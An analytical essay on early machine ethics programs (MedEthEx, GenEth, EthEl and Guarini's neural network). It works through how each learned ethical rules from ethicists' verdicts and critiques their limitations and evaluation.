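- **Surgery.** A patient with a very large but benign growth on his face refuses a simple and safe operation. His doctor believes that the refusal comes from depression. The doctor should try again.

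The table lists each case's scores in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy. The last column contains the duty differentials, which are the correct action's scores minus the other action's.

| Case | Correct action | Accept | Try again | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Accept | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | −4, −4, +3 |
| Virus | Accept | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −2, +2 |
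| Chemotherapy | Try again | −1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | +2, +2, −2 |
| Surgery | Try again | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +2, −1 | 0, +4, −2 |

In the antibiotic case, for example, accepting scores +2 for autonomy and trying again scores −1, so the differential is 2 − (−1) = 3. The positive differential means autonomy favours the correct action, and the two negative differentials mean the other duties count against it.

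Trying again is scored as if persuasion will work. In the antibiotic case, it gets +2 for nonmaleficence, meaning it will probably prevent severe harm, but a man with long-standing religious beliefs will probably refuse again. Unlike Jeremy, MedEthEx had no separate entry for likelihood. This doesn't change the verdict in the antibiotic case, because a lower score for trying again would only strengthen the argument for accepting his refusal. It matters more for the cancer patient, because a second conversation may have no effect on someone in deep denial.

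These numbers also show that no set of fixed, positive weights can produce the verdicts in both the chemotherapy and antibiotic cases. In the chemotherapy case, two points each of nonmaleficence and beneficence outweigh two points of autonomy. If the weights were fixed, doubling all the points would not change the verdict, so four points each of nonmaleficence and beneficence would outweigh four points of autonomy. But in the antibiotic case, just three points of autonomy outweigh four points each of nonmaleficence and beneficence.

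The scale is part of the reason that no set of weights reproduces MedEthEx's verdicts. If the team had scored accepting a fully autonomous refusal as +7 instead of +2, weights of 1.1 for nonmaleficence, 0.7 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would have reproduced all of them. The cases show that a program that only adds weighted scores cannot express how much a fully autonomous refusal counts on a scale from −2 to +2, but they don't prove that duties can't be weighed in general.

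### Learning the rule

The team used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules. The programmer supplies examples of a relation and marks each one true or false. The learner then looks for rules that cover all the true examples and none of the false ones. Here the relation was "supersedes", meaning that one action is ethically preferable to another. Each training case provided a true example, in which the correct action supersedes the incorrect one, and a false example with the two actions swapped. Swapping reverses every sign, so the four false examples were:

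- antibiotic: +4, +4, −3
- virus: 0, +2, −2
- chemotherapy: −2, −2, +2
- surgery: 0, −4, +2

A rule consisted of several clauses, and each clause set a minimum for each of the three differentials. Anderson and colleagues describe the learner as greedy, meaning that it started from a true example and covered as much of the surrounding space as it could without including a false one. It was also biased toward restricting as few duties as possible. Every number in the published rule is the lowest whole number that excludes the false examples, so the steps are easy to retrace.

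A clause that covers the antibiotic case must allow differentials of −4, −4 and +3, where the +3 is for autonomy. A clause with no minimums would also cover the false examples. Their autonomy differentials are −3, −2, +2 and +2, so a minimum of 3 for autonomy excludes all four. The other two duties need no minimum.

The virus case (0, −2, +2) takes more work. A minimum of −1 for autonomy excludes the swapped antibiotic and virus examples. The swapped chemotherapy example is still inside, but a minimum of −1 for nonmaleficence removes it. Only the swapped surgery example remains, with a beneficence differential of −4, and a minimum of −3 for beneficence deals with that. The same procedure gives the other two clauses:

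| Learned from | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Meaning in this dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | any | any | at least 3 | Accept every fully autonomous refusal |
| Virus | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 | Accept if there is no harm and no large loss of benefit |
| Chemotherapy | at least 1 | any | at least −2 | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and would lead to harm |
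| Surgery | any | at least 3 | at least −2 | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and would sacrifice a large benefit |

One action superseded the other if it satisfied at least one clause. To give advice, MedEthEx tested whether accepting superseded trying again, and vice versa, then recommended the action that superseded the other.

Anderson and Anderson (2009), in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, give an example that was not among the four cases. A patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, but this time the complications are unlikely to be severe. The differentials for accepting the refusal are −2, −2 and +3, which satisfy the antibiotic clause. Those for trying again are +2, +2 and −3, which satisfy no clause.

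### All 18 cases by hand

The dilemma allows only 18 profiles (3 × 3 × 2). Accepting the refusal can lead to no harm, some harm or severe harm, and it can sacrifice no benefit, some benefit or a large benefit. The refusal is either fully autonomous or not. The harm and benefit scores for trying again mirror those for accepting, so they add no further profiles.

Nine of the profiles involve a fully autonomous refusal. In each, accepting the refusal has an autonomy differential of 3, which satisfies the antibiotic clause however much harm would follow. Trying again has a differential of −3, which is below the autonomy minimum in every clause, so MedEthEx recommends accepting all nine refusals.

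For the nine refusals that are not fully autonomous, the rule gives these results:

| | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Large benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No harm** | Accept | Accept | Try again |
| **Some harm** | Try again | Try again | Try again |
| **Severe harm** | Try again | Try again | Try again |

That makes seven cases for trying again and two for accepting. The four clauses therefore reduce to one rule, which is to try again only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to some harm or the loss of a large benefit. No profile produces a contradiction or a tie.

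In *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, Wallach (2007) called MedEthEx "quite a lovely, little logical system" working in "a very confined ethical universe". He put the number of cases at 16, but his description is fair, because there were so few profiles that an ethicist could have filled in the whole table in an afternoon.

The learner's success also depended on which four cases the team gave it. Only the surgery clause covers the surgery profile, and the other three clauses cover the remaining 17. If the team had instead used a surgery patient who would also suffer some harm without the operation, the chemotherapy clause would have covered him, and the learner would not have needed a surgery clause. It also would not have had to limit the loss of benefit in the virus clause. The resulting rule would have accepted the original surgery patient's refusal, against the ethicists' judgement.

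### Was this a discovery?

Anderson and Anderson say the principle was implicit in ethicists' judgements but nobody had stated it before. They offer it as evidence that machine learning can discover new and useful ethical principles.

"Discover" seems too strong a word. The scoring already contained every idea in the principle: the line between full and partial autonomy, the levels of harm and the levels of benefit. The program only had to find the boundary between accepting and trying again in the table's nine squares, which anyone who had the nine verdicts could see at a glance. It condensed the ethicists' judgements and extended them from four profiles to 18.

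The novelty is also less striking given where the judgements came from. The team took the correct answers from *Deciding for Others* (1989), by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist. Buchanan and Brock had argued there that the standard of competence for making a decision should rise with the harm the decision risks. Their principle is different because it concerns whether a patient is competent at all, but it already includes the idea that a doubtful refusal deserves more scrutiny when more is at stake.

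Anderson and Anderson report that the rule gives the correct answer in all 14 other cases, but the project itself set the standard of correctness. They believed that medical ethicists would agree with the answers, but they cite no survey of ethicists. Anderson and colleagues also don't say whether the project's ethicist wrote down her verdicts on the 14 profiles before she saw the rule's recommendations. If she saw the recommendations first, she could easily have agreed with them because they seemed sensible.

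Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to using ethicists' intuitions at all. They say that intuitions respond to morally irrelevant features of a situation and that ethicists' intuitions do not differ significantly from other people's. They acknowledge in a footnote that their evidence for the second claim is indirect, because the review they cite looked at whether ethicists behave in line with their beliefs.

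Summarizing the cases in a one-sentence principle is still useful. A nurse can apply the principle more easily than she can consult a book of cases, and an ethicist who disagrees with it can point to the table entry she would change. Anderson and Anderson similarly say that if a framework like theirs doesn't resolve disputed dilemmas, it will at least show precisely what the ethicists disagree about.

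### Does harm count for more than lost benefit?

Anderson and colleagues also say the principle supports Ross's view that violating nonmaleficence is worse than violating beneficence. In the table, some harm is enough to justify trying again, but losing some benefit is not.

This comparison is only indirect. The two duties never conflict in this dilemma, because the recommended treatment is never worse than refusal on either one. The table instead compares each duty with autonomy.

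Even the indirect comparison depends on a single square, the one with some harm and no lost benefit, and none of the training cases had that profile. The cancer patient stood to suffer some harm and lose some benefit, but the learner dropped the benefit from his clause because it could exclude the false examples without it. A different rule could treat the two duties equally. It would assign one point each for some harm and some lost benefit, and two points each for severe harm and a large lost benefit. It would call for trying again with a partly autonomous patient when the total reached two. This rule gives the right answer in all four training cases and differs from MedEthEx's rule only in that square.

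The training cases don't support giving harm more weight than lost benefit. The support for Ross's view comes from the learning program's bias toward simple clauses and the ethicists' verdict on one profile. If the ethicists reached that verdict because they already agreed with Ross, it gives his view no further support.

The rule also fails when the two duties do conflict. Suppose a patient must choose between a treatment that prevents some harm and another that brings a large benefit, and autonomy favours neither. The differentials for the safer treatment are +2, −4 and 0, which satisfies the chemotherapy clause. For the more beneficial one they are −2, +4 and 0, which satisfies the surgery clause. Each treatment therefore supersedes the other, so the rule can't show whether harm or benefit matters more. The team did not design the rule for such choices and expected to refine it as new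 cases came up.

### Too much respect for autonomy, or too little?

The Andersons used the same principle in a second program, EthEl, which decided when to remind an elderly patient to take her medicine and when to report a refusal to a supervisor. One of their arguments for Ross's approach had been that it allows for "needed exceptions" to single-principle theories.

Lucas and Comstock (2015) reply in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* that this begs the question against utilitarianism. A utilitarian denies that the exceptions are needed. If the most beneficial action conflicts with a common intuition about rights, she may conclude that the intuition is wrong. The Andersons can't count the exceptions as an advantage of Ross's theory without first showing that the exceptions are justified.

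Lucas and Comstock prefer a form of utilitarianism in which an action's expected effect on happiness has to be good enough, but not necessarily the best possible. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* describes an imaginary successor to EthEl, called HedonMed, that would work this way. HedonMed would treat autonomy as an important part of a patient's welfare, but in rare cases it would override even a fully autonomous decision for the sake of that welfare.

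The two approaches could give different answers in the antibiotic case. The man will probably die without the drug, and the only question is whether to talk to him again. A utilitarian could say that another conversation would burden him little and might save his life. Non-utilitarians might agree, since nobody is proposing to force the drug on him. MedEthEx could not reach that conclusion, because the team had marked accepting his refusal as correct and the learner had to fit that answer.

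Agreement with expert intuition is one of the Andersons' four tests for an ethical theory, so for them the exceptions are evidence against utilitarianism. That explains their choice, but a utilitarian will ask why intuitions should have this authority.

Her position is awkward too, at least as Lucas and Comstock present it. They agree that a moral theory has to start from considered judgements. They expect HedonMed to give much the same results as EthEl at first, and to avoid any recommendation so objectionable that its users would switch it off. They also say their theory reaches the same verdict as Ross's in the case the Andersons explored. The objection therefore defeats one argument for building on Ross, but it doesn't show that any of the program's advice was wrong.

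Hooker and Kim make the opposite objection, that the scores protect autonomy too weakly. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, because this will please the media and raise the share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point of benefit, they say, the system must score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to prevent this, whereas −2 would be enough with one shareholder.

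MedEthEx did not add up points, although they assume in their arithmetic that it did. Lucas and Comstock make the same assumption in describing EthEl. In the antibiotic case, addition would give trying again a total of 3 and accepting the refusal a total of −2, but the program's verdict was to accept. Its antibiotic clause protects a fully autonomous refusal whatever the other scores are, and no benefit can score more than 2.

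But the shareholder example does show that MedEthEx could not distinguish a sacrifice someone chooses to make from one that other people impose on him. MedEthEx considered one patient at a time, so the autonomy, harm and benefit all belonged to the same person, and it used only one number for each duty.

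## Could a program find the morally relevant features with an ethicist's help?

MedEthEx's builders chose its three duties, and the scale for each, before giving the program any cases. In 2009, Anderson and Anderson announced that they would stop fixing the duties and scales in advance and assume only that every ethical dilemma involves at least one duty. The result was GenEth, which they called a general ethical dilemma analyzer. An ethicist entered cases one at a time, and the program prompted the ethicist with questions until it had enough duties and degrees to tell the cases apart. It then learned a rule by inductive logic programming, as MedEthEx had.

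### The parts of a dilemma

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, define the program's five basic terms:

- A feature is something ethically relevant about an action, such as harm or respect for autonomy. An integer gives the degree to which it is present (positive) or absent (negative).
- A duty is an obligation to minimise or maximise one feature. An integer gives the degree to which an action satisfies the duty (positive) or violates it (negative).
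- An action is a list of these integers, one for each duty.
- A case is a comparison of two actions, in the form of a list of duty differentials. Positive and negative cases correspond to MedEthEx's true and false examples.
- A principle is a rule for saying when one action is preferable to another, built from alternative clauses like MedEthEx's.

With *n* duties and *m* clauses, a principle has this form:

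(Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

Here Δd₁ is the differential for the first duty, and v₁,₁ is the minimum the first clause sets for it. A minimum at the bottom of the scale excludes nothing, so the printed rules omit it.

### Contradictions as a source of features

GenEth detected a contradiction when two cases had identical scores but opposite verdicts. If both verdicts were right, the cases had to differ in some way that the scores did not capture. GenEth could not identify the morally relevant features of a story, so the ethicist had to resolve the contradiction by naming a feature that only one case had, using finer degrees for an existing feature, or changing a verdict.

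Anderson and Anderson, in *GENETH*, an earlier paper on the program, work through an example. A device has reminded a patient to take a medicine, the patient has not agreed to take it, and the device can either notify an overseer or not. The dialogue ran as follows:

1. The patient will suffer harm without the medicine, so the device should notify. The ethicist named harm as the relevant feature. GenEth inferred a duty to minimise it and scored notifying at +1 and not notifying at −1.
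2. GenEth asked for a case with the opposite verdict. The ethicist entered one in which the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and named benefit as the feature. Since the right action lacked the benefit, GenEth inferred a duty to *minimise* benefit and asked for confirmation. The ethicist said no, so it recorded a duty to maximise benefit. But now the right action did worse on the only duty in the case, which GenEth did not allow, so it asked for another feature. The ethicist supplied respect for autonomy, and added it to the first case too.
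3. In the third case the medicine would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the device should notify. The scores were the same as in the second case, so GenEth reported a contradiction. The ethicist resolved it by widening the scale for benefit from ±1 to ±2.
4. In the fourth case the benefit was small again, but the patient did not respond at all, and the device should notify. This contradicted the second case. The ethicist named a new feature, interaction, and GenEth added a duty to maximise it.

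The final rule prefers one action to the other if it meets any of these conditions:

- harm differential at least 1
- interaction at least 1
- benefit at least 3
- harm at least −1, benefit at least −3, autonomy at least −1 and interaction at least −1

Anderson and Anderson say that after the third case, before interaction came in, GenEth had rediscovered a principle equivalent to MedEthEx's for this dilemma. The match is exact for refusals that are not fully autonomous. But autonomy now ranged only from −1 to +1, so the ethicist could not mark a refusal as fully autonomous, and the new rule has no counterpart to the clause that made MedEthEx accept all such refusals. If the man who refused antibiotics on religious grounds had been this device's patient, it would have notified the overseer. Anderson and Anderson explain in a footnote that the new dilemma did not need such a wide range for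 autonomy because it was meant for autonomous systems. The learning program played no part in narrowing the range, which was a substantive ethical choice.

The fourth case also shows how much the dialogue left to the ethicist. Someone else might have said that a silent patient has not exercised his autonomy, so leaving him alone deserves a lower autonomy score. That would also have removed the contradiction, without adding a duty of interaction. The two repairs could give different advice about a silent patient who has missed a pill that hardly matters. Under the published rule, silence alone is enough to satisfy a clause that favors notifying. GenEth had detected that the coding was missing something, but it could not determine which repair was better.

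An ethicist could reconcile almost any two verdicts in this way, even if one was mistaken. Suppose he had wrongly decided to notify the overseer about one patient but not about another just like her. He could have invented a feature to distinguish them, and GenEth would have accepted it as long as the preferred action did better on at least one duty. The feature would at least appear in the program's list, where a colleague could object to it.

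GenEth is a little closer to Rawls's reflective equilibrium than MedEthEx was, because the ethicist can change her verdict on a case. However, GenEth prompts her to reconsider when two cases clash. If she instead finds a principle convincing and concludes that a verdict must be wrong, she would have to edit the case on her own initiative.

### Learning to take over a car

The 2014 paper's main example is a car that can take control from its driver. When the driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something, the car must either take over or leave the driver in control. The ethicist ended up with duties to maximise five things: preventing collisions, staying in the lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people.

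The table gives the right action's duty differentials in the six cases.

| Case | Right action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An object is ahead, and the driver moves into a clear lane | Leave | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. The driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take over | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | Leave | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
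| 4. A hay bale is ahead, the driver starts to brake, and the car behind is too close to stop | Take over | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| 5. The driver is greatly exceeding the limit for no apparent reason | Take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| 6. A person is ahead, and the driver has not braked | Take over | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

The driver cannot change lanes in cases 4 and 6, and the scores are surprising. Taking over earns four points for preventing harm in case 4, where there is a hay bale ahead and a car close behind, but only two in case 6, where there is a person in front of the car. Case 6 also has no collision score, apparently because the collision duty concerns damage to vehicles.

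GenEth started with all the minimums as low as possible, so that every comparison satisfied the rule, and raised them until the rule excluded the negative cases. If that also excluded a positive case, it added another clause. The rule developed like this:

| After | The rule prefers an action if |
|---|---|
| Case 1 | autonomy is at least −1 |
| Case 2 | lane is at least −1 and autonomy is at least −1; or lane is at least 1 |
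| Case 3 | no change |
| Case 4 | lane is at least 1; or lane is at least −1, autonomy at least −1 and harm at least −3; or collision is at least 1 |

After case 1, the program only had to exclude the same case with the actions swapped, which has an autonomy differential of −2, so a minimum of −1 was enough. In case 2, this rule wrongly accepted leaving a drifting driver in control, which has an autonomy differential of +2. Adding a lane minimum of −1 excluded that action, but the right action still failed the autonomy minimum, so the program added a second clause for it.

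The ethicist added duties concerning speed and harm in case 3, considering them relevant to the hospital trip. With only the three original duties, case 3 would have had the same scores and verdict as case 1, so there would have been no contradiction to make GenEth request more duties. The rule already gave the right answer for case 3, so it did not yet include the two new duties.

The ethicist had to widen the scales for collision and harm to ±2 because of Case 4, and the program then needed three clauses. Its clause for the hay bale uses the one-point difference in collision and not the four-point difference in harm, since either difference alone was enough to separate the right action from the wrong ones.

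Under the rule as it stood after four cases, the car would have let the driver hit the person in case 6. Leaving the driver in control has differentials of +2 for autonomy and −2 for harm, with zeros elsewhere. That satisfies the middle clause, because −2 is above the harm minimum of −3, while taking over satisfies no clause. Anderson and Anderson are right to call the program's verdicts on untested cases provisional.

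After all six cases, the rule prefers an action if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- lane at least 1
- collision at least 1
- harm at least 1
- speed at least 1 and harm at least −1
- lane, autonomy, speed and harm all at least −1

In Anderson and Anderson's paraphrase, staying in one's lane is important, the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. They acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system would have to do.

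### A case in which the rule endorses both actions

The paraphrase sounds sensible, but it doesn't mention what happens when these considerations conflict. Consider a change to one detail of case 6, so that the neighbouring lane is empty. The driver is staying in the lane and will hit the person. The car could take over, swerve into the empty lane and miss her. Anderson and Anderson do not discuss this case, but it can be worked out from their published rule, using the same scores of +1 and −1 for lane, autonomy and harm:

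| | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm | Clause satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lane and hit the person | 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 | −2 | lane at least 1 |
| Swerve and miss her | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | +2 | harm at least 1 |

The rule makes each action preferable to the other, so it supports both. MedEthEx's rule had the same flaw when harm conflicted with benefit, but that conflict could not arise in the dilemma it was built for, whereas here the contradiction arises in an ordinary traffic emergency.

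The cause is that none of the six training cases has a difference in both lane and harm, so the program had no example of how to weigh one against the other. It also kept every minimum as low as the cases allowed. In case 2, the driver drifts out of the lane but nobody is in danger, and the resulting clause favors staying in the lane without setting any minimum for harm.

The earlier *GENETH* paper illustrates the problem of loose minimums with a single duty that an action can satisfy (+1), violate (−1) or not affect (0). If the only training case has a differential of +2, its negative has −2, and a minimum of −1 separates them. That minimum correctly covers an untested differential of +1, but it also covers 0, where neither action is better. Although the paper doesn't mention it, the minimum also covers −1, where the accepted action does slightly worse on the only duty. Anderson and Anderson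 fix the problem with ties by entering them as negative cases, which raises the minimum to 1.

A seventh case would repair the driving rule in the same way. If the ethicist enters the swerve as the right action, the swapped version becomes a negative case, and the lane clause has to exclude it while still covering case 2. Of the five duties, only harm can separate the two cases, because the negative case scores at least as well as case 2 on the others. The clause becomes "lane at least 1 and harm at least −1", which leaves swerving as the only endorsed action.

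The repair is narrow, though, because staying in the lane can still conflict with preventing a collision between vehicles, and preventing such a collision can conflict with preventing harm to people. Each of these conflicts would need its own case. GenEth could prompt the user for cases with combinations of duties that the principle did not yet cover, but whether the ethicist finds the dangerous combinations depends on how long she keeps supplying cases.

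The rule can be read as declaring a tie. In the 2014 paper, a principle sorts actions into ordered groups, and actions in the same group are equally preferable. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, add that a system may choose any action in the top group. On this reading, the car is permitted to either hit the person or miss her.

The reading also fails once there are three actions. Suppose the car itself is driving, so autonomy is not at stake, and it can do one of the following:

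- keep going (lane +1, harm −2)
- swerve (lane −1, harm +1)
- brake in the lane (lane +1, harm 0)

Under the six-case rule, swerving ties with both braking and keeping going, yet braking is strictly better than keeping going. The relation is therefore not transitive, although the 2014 paper says it is and a sorting program relies on transitivity. A program might go through the list of actions and switch to the next one whenever the rule rates it at least as good as the current one. That program would end by hitting the person if the list runs brake, swerve, keep going, and by braking if the order is reversed.

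Anderson and Anderson compared their learner with a decision tree, another standard method, and criticized the tree because its rule covered fewer untested cases. Wide coverage is useful when the extra verdicts are right, but in the swerving case it causes the learner's rule to accept both actions.

### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate GenEth's principles, Anderson and Anderson gave ethicists the same dilemmas as the system and counted how often the ethicists chose the same action as the system. They called this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal for deciding whether a machine is intelligent. The dilemmas came from four domains in which GenEth had learned a principle: medication reminders, treatment refusals of the kind MedEthEx handled, search and rescue, and assisted driving.

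Five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 140 answers. The 2014 paper says at one point that there were 28 questions in each domain, but that would have produced 560 answers. Seventeen of the questions were training cases. The other 11 were new, such as whether to take over from a driver who is slightly over the speed limit.

The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of the 140 answers, or 88%. But one of them was the project's ethicist, who agreed with it every time. The other four disagreed with it on three, three, four and seven questions. Without the project's ethicist, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%.

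That is still high, but the 17 training questions do not test whether the system can extend its principles to new cases, because GenEth's principles are designed to reproduce every verdict the system learned from. An outside ethicist who agrees with the system on a training question is agreeing with the verdict someone entered. That is useful evidence of consensus, but not of how well the system learned. The 88% combines training questions with questions about new cases.

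Anderson and Anderson stress that a majority of the five ethicists agreed with the system on every question, and take this to show a consensus. All five agreed with it on 17 questions. The other 11 drew 17 dissents in total, with no more than two on any question, since three would have been a majority. Six questions must therefore have had two dissents and five must have had one. The project's ethicist never dissented, so the four outside ethicists split evenly on the six questions with two dissents. The majority on those six, more than a fifth of the test, depended on the vote of a person who had helped to build the system.

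The ethicists disagreed most about treatment refusals. Anderson and Anderson reply that an autonomous machine is unlikely to work in such a sensitive area, and that the ethicists agreed more clearly in the other three domains. This reply is reasonable if the goal is to build a robot, but it defends MedEthEx less well, because its builders started with this dilemma partly because they expected medical ethicists to agree about it.

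They also expected agreement to rise if they reworded the questions to point more clearly to the ethical features. It probably would, but they would then have identified some of what matters themselves, and that is the harder part of the task. Whether agreement with ethicists is the right standard is a separate question.

### From advice to robots

The Andersons also used their method to choose a robot's actions. Their 2010 *Scientific American* article, *Robot Be Good*, describes how they programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, with the kind of principle that EthEl used for medication reminders. Nao could find a patient, bring the medicine and email an overseer.

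The overseer, typically a doctor, entered when the patient should take the medicine, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, the greatest good it could do, and how many hours each effect would take. The robot used these figures to adjust its duty scores as time passed. A refusal that did not matter at ten o'clock could therefore justify a second reminder at noon, and an email once the patient risked harm or the loss of considerable benefit.

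The Andersons imagined a more complete version of EthEl that would sort its possible actions by a principle throughout the day. With a full battery, it would visit residents and offer help. It would interrupt its rounds to find a nurse for someone in distress, and return to its charger when the battery ran low.

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a robot with six possible actions and seven duties that the project's ethicist had developed with GenEth. The robot reduced its surroundings to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the battery was low or the patient had refused medication. A decision tree turned those facts into duty scores, which the principle used to sort the actions. The tree had learned from examples that the ethicist also provided, so both the choice of duties and the scoring of actions depended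 on the ethicist's judgement.

GenEth was attractive partly because it could trace a recommendation to a clause and then to the cases behind it. An engineer could see, for example, that the car had taken over because of the clause that came from the case of the drifting driver. But Liao and colleagues wrote that the existing robot could not explain its actions, because much of its knowledge was implicit, including the link between what it perceived and the scores. They proposed a formal system of arguments to make that knowledge explicit.

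Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, surveyed several such systems and found that their case studies either used very simple ways of interpreting a situation or assumed that the information arrived in a suitable form. They also noted that the features differed in how abstract they were. The Nao robot, for example, used both "readiness", which is mainly about battery charge, and "good". GenEth's dialogue could add a feature when two cases clashed, but it had no test for whether the feature was too broad, too narrow or already part of another one. Dennis and Fisher thought nobody yet had a good account of what makes a suitable ethical feature.

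*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025), a recent prototype, divides the work differently. The expert starts with broad principles such as beneficence and privacy, a language model drafts specific rules for a robot's planning task, and the expert reviews and ranks those rules.

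## Can a program judge cases without stated principles?

MedEthEx and GenEth each turned ethicists' verdicts into a written rule. Moral particularists doubt that any finite list of rules can capture good moral judgement, because a feature that counts for an action in one case may count against it in another. If a joke will amuse people, that is usually a reason to tell it, but if they would be laughing at a child's stammer, their amusement makes telling it worse. Generalists think moral judgement rests on principles, though perhaps more careful ones than "amuse people". The philosopher Marcello Guarini, in *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011), describes this as a dispute about how to understand and conduct ethical reasoning, not about which actions are right.

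Jonathan Dancy, one of the most radical particularists, believes that moral questions have right answers but that nobody needs principles to find them. When critics asked how anyone could then learn right from wrong, he suggested that artificial neural networks might show how. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units, without needing to be given a moral rule. Guarini built one to examine Dancy's suggestion.

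### What counts as a principle

In a later article on the network, Guarini distinguishes two kinds of principle, or "standard". A total standard has no exceptions. If "killing is wrong" is a total standard and Jack killed Jill, then Jack did wrong, whatever else is true. A contributory standard specifies only whether a feature counts for or against an action. Killing counts against an action, but if Jill killed Jack in self-defence, the self-defence counts in favour of what she did and may outweigh the killing. Ross's prima facie duties are roughly contributory standards.

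Dancy rejects both kinds of standard. Most people already accept exceptions to "killing is wrong", so the harder question is whether contributory standards can be defended. Guarini defends a weak version, in which a feature always counts in the same direction but its strength can vary. If bank robbers plan in detail how to kill the tellers, the planning makes the killing worse. In a war of self-defence, careful planning may make killing less bad by helping to keep it within limits. Killing counts against the action in both cases. A strict version would also fix the strength, as in the fixed-weight scheme that MedEthEx's builders had rejected.

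The joke is a harder case for Guarini because amusement seems to count in favour in some cases and against in others. He can allow for this by attaching conditions to the standard, so that amusement counts in favour unless it comes from cruelty. But the list of conditions has to be "surveyable", his term for short enough that people can use it in their reasoning. If the exceptions never end, the particularist is right for practical purposes.

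A computer could handle a much longer list. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, points out that the 200 million lines of code in one operating system would fill about 1,000 volumes, and computers run it without difficulty. A moral principle of that length might work inside a program, but nobody who took the program's advice could check the principle.

### Jack, Jill and the network

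The network classified short descriptions in which Jack or Jill killed the other or allowed the other to die. Each description also included a motive or a consequence, such as making money or saving innocent lives. According to Wallach, the first version learned from 22 cases, and Guarini then tested it on another 38. Wallach gives no percentage but calls the network "relatively good" at separating permissible from impermissible actions.

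Wallach reports that the network could become biased for or against one sex if the training set did not include matching cases for Jack and Jill. For example, it might learn that Jack may not kill Jill for money without learning that Jill may not kill Jack for money.

The network could not find such a mistake itself. A person had to notice that two verdicts differed only because Jack and Jill had changed places, decide that this should make no difference, and add the missing cases. Guarini concluded in 2006 that classifying cases might not require explicit principles, but that reclassifying them after reflection on an earlier verdict seemed to. People revise a verdict by comparing similar cases and asking whether the difference between them matters, and an answer such as "the killer's sex is irrelevant" is a principle. Guarini added that building a machine that could not question its initial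 training would mean assuming that its designer had made no mistakes.

A particularist could reply that a person may simply see that the two cases are alike, without consulting a rule. It may feel that way, but if someone else thinks the cases differ, she has to explain why they don't, which is difficult without a general claim about what matters. The argument is stronger for an advisory program than for a private judgement, because the program's users need reasons they can assess.

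### What the network had learned

Guarini later trained a larger version on 59 cases and tested it on 267. The network received each case one phrase at a time, encoded as numbers: "Jill", then "kills", then "Jack", then the motive or consequence. A hidden layer of 24 units processed each phrase. Another 24 units stored a copy of the hidden layer's previous state, which gave the network a short memory. A single output unit gave the verdict, with a target of 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. The network learned much better when Guarini gave it target verdicts as each case unfolded, not just at the end.

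Guarini wanted to understand a kind of argument that Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous in 1971. In her example, you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argued that you may disconnect yourself, and that the case resembles pregnancy after rape because in both, force has made one life dependent on another. Some people who had opposed abortion in such pregnancies changed their minds. They must have seen the two cases as similar while still judging them differently, and Guarini wanted to know how that was possible.

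Guarini trained the network to classify allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible. It learned from four cases of each kind and gave the same verdicts on all 33 test cases of each kind. He then examined the hidden layer, where the activity of the 24 units places each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space. The training data didn't specify which cases were similar, but the network had grouped them as a by-product of learning the verdicts. Guarini took one case of killing to escape a burden and measured its distance from the permissible and impermissible cases, using a statistic that accounts for how widely each group is spread. The case was closer to the permissible ones, even though the network's final verdict was "impermissible".

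His explanation is that the network counted killing against an action and freedom from a burden in its favor. Freedom from the burden outweighed the killing in the hidden layer, but not at the output. Two further tests supported this. The network rejected "Jill kills Jack" when no motive or consequence was given. It accepted the action when he replaced "kills" with a meaningless input and added that freedom from an imposed burden resulted. The two features seemed to contribute separately, which suggests that the network had acquired contributory standards without anyone stating them.

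The test with "Jill kills Jack" is less independent than it looks. Guarini writes that he never directly trained the network on such cases, but he did train it to classify longer cases before they were complete. If the network received a target after the words "Jill kills Jack" in a longer case, it had already learned the verdict for the short one.

A more general problem with using the network against Dancy is that the verdicts it learned came from the person who trained it. If killing always counted against an action in those verdicts, a network that learned them well would reflect that pattern. A particularist could supply other verdicts, in which amusement sometimes counts for an action and sometimes against it, and a network with a hidden layer can learn such reversals too. Guarini's result does weaken Dancy's suggestion, because it shows that a system can learn without stated principles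 and still behave as though it had some, but it can't show that moral reasons follow contributory standards.

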